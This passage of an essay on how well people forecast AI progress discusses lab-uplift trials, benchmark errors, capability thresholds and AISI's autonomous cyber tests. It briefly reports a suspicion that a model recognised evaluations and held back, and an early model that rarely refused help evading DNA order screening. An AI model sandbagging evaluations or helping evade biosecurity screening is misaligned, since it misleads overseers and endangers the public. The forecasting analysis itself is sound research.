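Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median prediction for the group with language models was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of their predictions ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

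The forecasters may have reacted too strongly. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%, so even 2025 models might have achieved the rate the forecasters now expect in 2030. Parry and colleagues wonder whether the new predictions will prove too low, as most short-term predictions of benchmark scores have.

Repeating the trial once at the same size would not settle this. If the true rate is 7%, about four in five such trials would have between three and eight successes, a measured rate between 4% and 10%. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial but has not yet published results for newer models.

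Estimates of danger did not rise with AI scores on the virology test either. The experts in the earlier survey had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. By the time the institute surveyed the 77 forecasters, o3 had reached that level, but their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. This doesn't prove that the first panel misjudged the link between the test and the danger, because the two panels answered slightly different questions and AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime.

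### Why the error changed direction

The choice of forecasters doesn't explain the reversal. Both surveys included superforecasters and biosecurity experts, and both groups underestimated AI on the test and overestimated it in the laboratory trial. Superforecasters had the lowest expectations for the trial and so were the most accurate, as on climate technology in the XPT. Their caution can explain why they did better than other groups, but not why every group's forecasts were too high.

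The trial's main outcome was also harder to reach than it may have looked, because it required success at three tasks. Someone with a 65% chance at each of three independent tasks has only a 27% chance of completing them all. A forecaster who expected novices to do fairly well at each task could have overestimated how many would complete all three.

The cell culture results count against many people's first explanation for the result, which was physical skill. Cell culture depends heavily on what biologists call tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and by watching others. Yet more than half of the novices managed it without any AI, a much higher share than Hong and colleagues had expected. Language models also seemed to help most on this task, and people who had them succeeded about six days sooner on average.

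In DNA assembly, by contrast, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set by reading their sequences, which takes no handwork. Of the participants who had language models, 16% completed the task, compared with 18% of those who did not, even though language models should be good at this first step.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 77 people with language models, 60 asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 people used the right pieces, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

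Of the 29 novices who chose the right pieces, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, a fairly good rate for beginners, and it measures their skill at the bench better than 12 out of all 56 does. It may overstate novices' skill, because people who chose the right pieces were perhaps also more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues come from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and SecureBio has argued before that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier. Still, the notebooks show that many participants had gone wrong before manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

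Models that beat most virologists on a test could still give novices such poor advice because experts write the test questions, using technical language and including the relevant details. A novice has to work out what the model needs to know, and then notice when the answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

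Participants may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Yet people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so using them more in the same way would probably not have changed the result much. METR (2026) points out that a trial's results depend on both the model's ability and its users' skill, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Trials may therefore underestimate what AI will eventually enable people to do, even when they correctly measure how much it helps beginners today.

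### People and AI on a computer

A study without any laboratory work helps separate these explanations. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible, they also outperformed experts who had no AI.

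Even so, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the virology test, novices with language models scored 28%, while o3 by itself had scored about 44%. The novices still benefited a great deal from the models' help. A wrong answer to one problem didn't affect the others, whereas a wrong choice of DNA in the laboratory trial could ruin weeks of later work.

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR's later data suggested a speed-up, but they were hard to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

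The developers did all their work on a computer, so a lack of physical skill can't explain why the forecasts were too optimistic. But in both trials, people had to decide when to ask an AI system for help, check its answers and fit them into a longer job. Benchmark scores contain little information about how well people do these things.

AI agents can now do much longer jobs without a person, and forecasts of their performance have a mixed record. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld, too high for SWE-bench Verified and about right for RE-Bench. All four use software or a fixed scoring rule to decide whether the agent succeeded, a check that much of a scientist's work lacks.

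*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on these less tidy decisions. It gave them the records available at each of 20 points when a real laboratory had to choose its next experiment, then graded their choices against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

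So the gap between knowing and choosing persists in some of the strongest models of September 2026. With only 20 tasks and one attempt each, the scores are imprecise, and an agent could lose marks for a sensible experiment that the laboratory didn't choose. Nobody seems to have published forecasts of the scores beforehand, so we can't use them to tell whether forecasters expect too much or too little of agents on such work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern in a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which scientists reported using AI a lot but getting less help from it in the laboratory.

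### Driverless cars

The best-known overestimates of AI in the physical world are about driverless cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

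Urmson's date was close for the first service. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. He was more wrong about how quickly the cars would spread. Driverless cars still provided only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. By early 2026 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities, but most children who were 11 in 2015 have needed a licence.

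Driving also requires a kind of reliability that benchmarks don't measure. An 80% success rate can set a record on a benchmark, but passengers and regulators judge a fleet of cars by its rare failures. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so a company's cars must drive a great many miles to show that they are safer than human drivers.

Urmson and Musk were building the technology they described, and their statements were closer to targets than to forecasts with probabilities, so those statements are poor evidence about independent forecasters. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious. Their median date for AI to outperform people at driving a truck was 2027, which may turn out about right. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to make 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in 2027. To reach that level, their share would have to double about every eight months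 for three years from late 2024.

### Using a correction on another kind of task

The forecasts with known results fall into three groups. The counts are approximate because some results appear in more than one survey and a few forecasts proved wrong before their official deadline.

| Kind of task | Forecasts with known results | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | About a dozen, plus many of Metaculus's benchmark questions | Mostly too low |
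| Multi-step work on a computer | Four benchmarks, all from one survey for 2025 | Two too low, one too high, one about right |
| Effects that depend on people or physical processes | Two randomised trials, plus AI revenue and use at work in 2025 | Too high for the trials, too low for revenue and use |

Only the first group has enough results to suggest a bias in one direction, and many of those results are correlated. In the third group, forecasters underestimated how fast companies and workers would adopt AI but overestimated how much it would help the people in the two trials. Both can be true, because people may pay for a tool that helps them a little, or that helps them with tasks other than those in a trial.

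The third group will also grow slowly. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. A benchmark can cost as much to create, but researchers can run it again on every new model.

A correction based on one group of questions can make forecasts for another much worse. Adding Hypermind's average error of 0.58 in log-odds to the median forecast for the laboratory trial would have raised it from 27% to 40%, when the outcome was 5.2%. A smaller upward correction would also have hurt, though less, because the forecast was already too high. The same shift improved the 2025 forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified. The size of past errors is therefore a safer guide to new kinds of questions than their direction. Forecasters have now been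 wrong by about 1.9 in log-odds in both directions, which is a good reason to use wide intervals for any new kind of question.

A forecaster can still use the benchmark record for real-world questions by dividing the outcome into steps. For DNA assembly in the Active Site trial, the figures from Rodriguez and colleagues give the following chain of steps for the people who had language models.

| Step | People who got this far | Share of the previous step |
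|---|---|---|
| Joined the group | 77 | |
| Asked for materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 41% |

Better models should mainly improve the choice of pieces and method, which resembles the work that benchmarks measure, so it makes sense to allow for faster progress than expected at those steps. The record doesn't justify the same allowance for the share of people who then succeeded at the hands-on work (41%), or for the number who never asked for materials (17).

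Suppose new models gave advice good enough that all 60 people chose correctly, and 41% of them still succeeded in the laboratory. About 25 of the 77 would then complete the task, or 32% instead of 16%. That is probably too optimistic, since some people would still misunderstand or ignore good advice. But if completion of all three core tasks rose in the same proportion, it would go from 5% to about 11%, which the forecasters' median does not reach until 2030.

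## Can past bias be used to correct the predicted date of a dangerous capability?

Most known forecasting errors are in scores, but a developer preparing safeguards needs a date. To convert an error in scores into an error in dates, an analyst has to estimate how fast AI systems will improve near the threshold, and that estimate can matter more than the size of the past error. A simpler method is to multiply each predicted wait by the ratio of actual to predicted waits in past forecasts. Used carelessly, this method greatly exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate progress, because only the capabilities that arrived early have a known date. The few forecasts that directly concern dangerous capabilities have a mixed record.

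### From points to months

Dividing the error in a predicted score by the yearly rate of progress near the threshold gives the error in the predicted date. A 10-point correction brings the date forward by three months if scores are rising by 40 points a year, but by two and a half years if they are rising by 4 points a year.

The AI Digest forecasts for the end of 2025 show how much the rate matters. The table gives each error divided by the benchmark's growth in log-odds during 2025, measured from the record at the time of the survey, including o3's scores.

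| Benchmark | Error (log-odds) | Growth in 2025 (log-odds) | When AI systems reached the forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | +1.03 | 2.1 | 6 months early |
| OSWorld | +0.57 | 2.1 | 3 months early |
| FrontierMath | +0.03 | 0.8 | less than a month early |
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.55 | 0.5 | 13 months late, at the 2025 pace |

The errors on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified are nearly the same size in log-odds, but one corresponds to three months and the other to more than a year. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the forecasts were too low by 0.27 in log-odds, but their dates were about a month too early. If we measure growth on SWE-bench Verified from the older record of 55%, the dates are instead about a month too late on average. Either way, the average error in time is small compared with the differences between benchmarks, so it gives little reason to change a predicted date.

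Hypermind's error on MATH equaled nearly three years of progress at the pace its forecasters expected. Scores rose faster than that over the following year, by 19 points, and at that pace the same error equals two years of progress. An analyst who corrects a date in advance knows only the expected pace, and the forecasters may have misjudged that too.

### Multiplying the predicted wait

If forecasters underestimate the pace of progress by a constant factor, their predicted dates will be off by more years for more distant thresholds. Suppose they expect scores to rise by 10 points a year, but the true rate is 20. AI systems will then cross a threshold 20 points away in one year instead of two, and a threshold 60 points away in three years instead of six. In both cases the actual wait is half the predicted one, so an analyst could correct the next forecast by halving the predicted wait.

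The XPT's question about the Mathematical Olympiad shows how strong such a correction can be. If a participant in October 2022 gave mid-2035 as the median date for an AI gold medal, the predicted wait was 12.7 years. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, after 2.75 years, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 0.22. For a participant who said mid-2030, the ratio is 0.36.

LEAP's experts put the median date for artificial general intelligence at 2050, about 24 years away, assuming it arrives this century. Multiplying that wait by 0.22 moves the date to 2031, and multiplying by 0.36 moves it to 2035. Both corrections are based on a single result from a mathematics competition, but they would move a forecast about general intelligence 15 to 19 years earlier.

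The ratio is also not useful if a capability exists before anyone knows about it. By the time the biosecurity experts had finished predicting when AI would match top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 could already do so. The actual wait was therefore about zero, which makes the ratio about zero too. Applying it to the other twelve capabilities in the survey would imply that AI already had all of them.

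### The forecasts that haven't come true yet

Even an unbiased forecaster's dates will look too late at first. Suppose the waits for ten dangerous capabilities are exponential, meaning that each has the same chance of arriving in any month until it arrives, and a forecaster correctly gives a median wait of five years for each. The share that arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/5), which is 24% after two years, so two or three of the ten will probably have arrived by then. Those will all have arrived before the median date, after a typical wait of 0.9 years.

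An analyst who looked only at these arrivals would calculate a ratio of 0.19 and conclude that the forecaster expects everything to take five times as long as it does, and this distortion fades slowly. The ratio from the Olympiad was 0.22, close to what an unbiased forecaster would produce.

| Years since the forecasts | Share of capabilities that have arrived | Typical wait among those | Ratio to the predicted five years |
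|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 0.9 years | 0.19 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.1 years | 0.42 |
| 10 | 75% | 3.4 years | 0.68 |
| 20 | 94% | 4.6 years | 0.91 |

Survival analysis avoids this error. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends while many patients are still alive, so they know only how long those patients have survived so far. If waiting times are exponential, the method estimates the arrival rate by dividing the number of capabilities that have arrived by the total waiting time so far for all capabilities, including those that have not yet arrived.

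Suppose two of the ten capabilities arrive, after 0.6 and 1.3 years, and the other eight are still missing after two years. The waiting times so far add up to 0.6 + 1.3 + (8 × 2) = 17.9 years. Two arrivals in 17.9 years is a rate of 0.11 a year, and dividing ln 2 (0.693) by that rate gives a median wait of 6.2 years. If a third capability had arrived after 1.5 years, the estimate would be 4.0 years. Both figures are reasonably close to the true value of five years, whereas an estimate from the two arrivals alone would be less than one year.

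These estimates are very uncertain. With only two arrivals, an 80% interval for the median wait runs from about 2 to 23 years. The Kaplan–Meier curve, another standard method, tracks the share of capabilities that haven't arrived, without assuming a particular distribution of waits. After two arrivals out of ten, the curve is at 80%, and it can't give a median until more arrivals bring it down to 50%.

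Real forecasts have different medians, so it is easier to add up the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each capability arriving by today and compare the total with the number that actually arrived. The imaginary forecaster expected 2.4 arrivals in two years. If six had arrived, that would be good evidence of bias, because the chance of six or more would be less than 2% if the forecaster were unbiased and the questions were independent.

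Counted the same way, the biosecurity survey is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. It covered thirteen capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI reached two of them early. If the wait for each capability were exponentially distributed with a median of ten years, an average of about 0.9 would arrive in the first year, and the chance of two or more arriving that year would be about one in five.

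That calculation favors the forecasters because it assumes a capability is as likely to arrive in the first month as in any later one. Many people who predict 2035 mean that they expect steady progress until about then. Suppose the ten imaginary waits follow a bell curve around five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Only 2.3% of capabilities would then arrive within two years, and the chance of seeing at least two out of ten would be about 2%. Two early arrivals are therefore ordinary if capabilities come from unpredictable breakthroughs, but strong evidence of bias if they come from a steady trend. Readers could tell which the forecaster meant from the full probability distribution, but not from the median alone.

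The superforecasters' average probability of an Olympiad gold by July 2025 was 2.3%. Taken alone, that is a bad miss, but if a tournament had ten independent questions about dates, there would be a 21% chance of at least one such miss even if the forecasters were right to give each event a 2.3% chance of happening this early. The XPT's unresolved questions include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists among those to check in 2030. A fair estimate of bias has to include such questions now, as predictions that have not failed yet.

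### Predictions about danger itself

In late 2023 Google DeepMind asked eight superforecasters when AI systems would reach some of the dangerous capability levels it wanted to track. They expected AI to reach some of the critical levels in "2025 or 2027", according to the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals* by Mary Phuong, a DeepMind researcher.

OpenAI's ratings of its own models offer only a rough check on these forecasts, because OpenAI defines its levels differently from Google and Phuong's summary covers only some of the levels. OpenAI first rated a model High in biology in July 2025, High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. All three dates fall within the forecast range of 2025 to 2027, so these forecasts show no sign of the delay found in the Olympiad forecasts.

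The Olympiad ratio would have made these forecasts worse. At the end of 2023, mid-2027 was three and a half years away. Multiplying that by 0.22 gives about nine months, which moves the predicted date to autumn 2024. OpenAI had not yet given any model a High rating in biology or cybersecurity by then.

Phuong also described two reasons why a threshold can have more than one date. First, Google designs its tests to give a warning some time before a capability becomes critical, so forecasts of the warning and the danger should differ. Second, the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out what a model can do. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by two or three months, and scores on most of the tests rose by about 20%. Within a few weeks, Google's researchers raised the scores by roughly another 30% through this kind of effort, a larger gain than the new model had brought.

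A pass-or-fail test gives little information about how close a failing model is to passing. Phuong's team has therefore tried to measure how much help a model needs to finish a task, in bits of information. The team splits the task into smaller parts, has a person choose the best of several next steps the model offers, or checks how likely the model was to take the steps a human expert took. Suppose a model needed 60 bits of help a year ago and needs 40 now. A straight line through those figures reaches zero in two years, which gives a date to plan for while the model is still failing the task.

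### The speed of progress in cybersecurity

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure directly how fast a dangerous capability is advancing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the 80% time horizons of the best models.

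In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

A predicted date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Reaching eight hours requires 4.9 more doublings, which would take 39 months at the older pace (about December 2028) or 23 months at the newer one (August 2027). By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

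So even the faster trend was more than a year too slow on this calculation. Six tasks is a very small sample, though, and AISI had timed human experts on only some of them. AISI also held scores down by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

In February 2026, an analyst who saw that the estimated doubling time had just fallen by 41% might have cut it by another 41%, to 2.8 months. That would have moved the predicted date for eight-hour tasks to November 2026, which was closer to the truth but still too late. But the same correction would have been much too strong for METR's broader set of software tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. The faster pace may be specific to cybersecurity or to AISI's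 tasks.

AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI did predict that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building this simulated company network, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded.

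OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the prediction was at least four months too late. AISI already knew that progress had been faster than its earlier trends, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year. This is some of the best evidence that people who know about past underestimation can still underestimate progress.

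However, the test was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router setting let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had switched off one of Windows's defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. These differences between the planned test and the real one may explain some of the forecasting error. Also, a prediction that something won't happen this year can only be wrong by underestimating the speed of progress.

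### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Anyone can check when a model reached a given benchmark score, but the date on which a model crosses a developer's capability threshold depends partly on the developer, which defines the threshold, chooses the tests and decides how much doubt to accept.

OpenAI's High rating in biology may have come well before the capability it describes. The rating requires that a model can meaningfully help novices, and OpenAI applied it in July 2025 as a precaution. The following month, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could give a novice such help (quoted in *AI and Biological Risk*). The Active Site trial, run that same summer, found that language models made little difference to whether novices could complete laboratory work. July 2025 is therefore the date on which OpenAI could no longer rule out the capability.

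*AI and Biological Risk*, published in 2025 after GPT-5 came out, put the median date for meaningful help to novices at late 2025. This forecast was already too late when it was published if judged by OpenAI's rating, but too early if the laboratory trial is a better guide. An analyst who calculates bias from the dates when companies declare a capability will count a company's caution as a forecasting error. The AI Digest respondents who gave a High biology rating a 30% chance may have misjudged OpenAI's caution as well as its models.

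Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have caused similar confusion. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards, saying that it could no longer clearly rule out the risks that level covers. It did not say that the model had definitely reached Level 3. Months later, forecasters on a prediction platform gave only a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce a Level 3 system before the end of 2025. Some of them had probably decided that applying the safeguards as a precaution didn't count as announcing a Level 3 system.

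Developers also change the definitions. In 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold for these weapons, CBRN-4, applied to models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic now uses CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. That much help might have been enough to cross the older threshold. Developers also drop some categories entirely, as OpenAI did with persuasion before the AI Digest question about it could resolve.

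People can disagree about whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity even if the definition's wording stays the same, because a model needs to meet only one of its two conditions. AISI considers its Zero Energy results evidence that the newest models can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal, and that ability is enough to reach the level.

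The evidence for the other condition, working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, is weaker. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Someone who had predicted when models would be able to attack many well-protected systems could reasonably say that they can't yet, even though OpenAI declared in September that the level had been reached.

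In the newest ratings, dated 17 November 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and that it is the first model OpenAI has released to reach High in AI self-improvement (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI has also begun to prepare for a Critical rating in biology, which would mean that a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new biological threat or could make a known one without human help. *AI and Biological Risk* had put the median date for models giving experts this kind of help at late 2026.

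Outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra gave conflicting evidence about how close it is to a dangerous capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology rather than a distinct jump. Mowshowitz reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements, while two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, which would make its scores too low and any date based on them too late.

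Forecasting surveys can separate capability from policy by asking two questions. The first would ask when a model will first pass a fixed test under stated conditions, such as breaking into a particular network with the model's safeguards off. The second would ask when a named developer will declare that a model has reached a named capability level. Records of past errors in benchmark forecasts are relevant to the first question, but they are of very little use for predicting how much doubt a company will tolerate when deciding whether to declare a level.

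### Preparing early without changing the forecast

If forecasters correct too little for past underestimation, safeguards arrive late. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget. Organisations that had planned for slower progress now have to redo their plans when the models already exist.

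Correcting too much also does harm. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it tightened the models' restrictions on cybersecurity and acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research. Infobae reports that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A developer that imposed such limits a year before they were needed would take a useful tool from defenders for no benefit. If an adviser keeps predicting dangers that don't arrive on time, officials may also ignore the next warning, even if it is right.

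A developer can weigh the harm of late safeguards against the harm of early ones without changing the forecast. Suppose each month that safeguards are late does four times as much harm as each month they are early. Delaying them by a month avoids one unit of harm if the model hasn't yet crossed the threshold, and adds four units if it has. The expected harms are equal when the chance that the model has crossed is 1/(1+4), or 20%. The developer should therefore have its safeguards ready by the 20th percentile of the forecast. If late safeguards were nine times as harmful, it should use the 10th percentile.

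Suppose a developer needs nine months to prepare for a dangerous capability and has a median forecast of 24 months for its arrival. If the forecast's 20th percentile is month 14, the work should start in month 5, ten months sooner than a plan based on the median. The median stays at 24 months, and anyone can later compare it with what happened. If the developer had instead shortened the whole forecast proportionally to make the median 14 months, the 20th percentile would have fallen to about month 8, leaving too little time for the nine months of preparation.

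If forecasts of this kind have often been wrong, but the record doesn't reliably show whether they tend to be too early or too late, the developer can still widen the range and keep the median. Widening this forecast by a quarter on a logarithmic scale moves the 20th percentile from month 14 to about month 12, so the work should start in month 3.

Preparing early has fewer drawbacks when the developer can build safeguards and leave them switched off. OpenAI's early work on the Critical level in biology includes four detailed scenarios of how a model might contribute to harm, and this work places no restrictions on users. Testing also takes time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and found that an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. OpenAI supplied a corrected version on 6 November, eleven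 days before the release.

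## Would it be better to choose less biased forecasters?

Instead of correcting a panel that forecasts too low, someone planning for a dangerous capability could rely on AI specialists, company leaders, a trend line or an AI forecasting system. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the people who expected the fastest progress were mostly the closest on benchmarks, but they did less well on other questions. Because progress was fast in that period, we can't tell from their record whether they are skilled forecasters or just tend to expect a lot of progress.

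### Who came closest from 2025 to 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though in his view only slightly, because what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

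Much of the comparison uses questions that Todd had answered himself as a LEAP member. So far, the outcomes for three of his five formal forecasts are within his intervals. His other two forecasts were far too low. He forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, but AI systems had nearly reached that level by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, less than half the score AI systems reached in 2025.

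These questions favour people who expect fast progress. Both misses were on hard mathematics or programming tests, where AI has improved especially quickly. Four of the five forecasts were for the end of 2026, so underestimates of best scores showed up before overestimates could, as with LEAP's other early results. The ranking is different on other questions from the same period. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and too high on a third, and superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial.

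Even specialists who study the pace of AI research have recently underestimated it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better ones) that METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate was about 2 times, although its range starts at 1.3.

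Anthropic's own staff made the opposite error and overestimated AI. According to Infobae, employees in informal polls said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because the employees had put little effort into them, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

### What company leaders get right and wrong

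Company leaders see new models months before the public does, which should help them forecast. But they also have to attract investors, customers and staff, which gives them a reason to promise a lot. Their record looks better or worse depending on who picks the predictions.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website by AI Forecast Ledger, grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged only one correct, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Another came from a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, so the list isn't limited to company leaders. Extreme predictions attract the most attention, so a list of the loudest ones will contain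 many failures.

Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) gives two more predictions and calls both failures. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in six months. The company's security chief, Jason Clinton, said in 2025 that AI "employees" with their own logins would start working inside large companies within a year. Under Todd's more generous rule, Amodei's prediction had until September 2026 to come true, and whether it did depends on whether we count only code at AI companies or all code.

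Leaders have been clearly wrong about the economy. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* quotes Altman in August 2026: "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to disrupt software businesses very quickly. He blamed the economy's inertia rather than slow progress in AI. Most forecasters had expected no large economic effects by now, so the groups that predicted slower change were more accurate here.

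Few of these statements come with a probability or a fixed test. An analyst can't calculate an outcome percentile for "AI agents will join the workforce", so can't tell how far to adjust the next such claim. A fairer record would cover every dated prediction a leader made, including the dull ones.

### Forecasters who expected too much

The AI Futures Project is unusual in having graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, on many measures. It first estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then revised that towards 75%. Todd cites a 2026 update that gives 70% to 90%, and he considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he compared. Something the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months at 65% of its pace and about 13 months at 90%.

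A scenario can be too fast overall but too slow on some subjects. In this one, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Mowshowitz also puts the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Multiplying all of the scenario's waiting times by 1.5, to match the overall pace of 65%, would have made both forecasts worse.

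The scenario describes the course of events its writers considered most likely (the mode). Their median forecast was later than the mode, because a project can run years late but only a little early. Someone who treats the scenario as a median forecast will therefore think its writers expected more progress than they did.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show that one person can overestimate some kinds of AI progress and underestimate others. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that in December 2024 she had predicted too much progress for 2025 on almost every benchmark in AI Digest's survey except FrontierMath. But she expected revenue to triple to about $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She noted that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating practical use.

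In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40. A month later METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and that she now expected a horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

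An analyst who lowered her next forecast to correct for optimism after seeing her 2025 results would have moved it in the wrong direction. We may never know how large the error would have been, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Extending the trend

Concern for reputation can't bias a trend line as it can a forecaster, but someone has to choose the line's starting date. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks.

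| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
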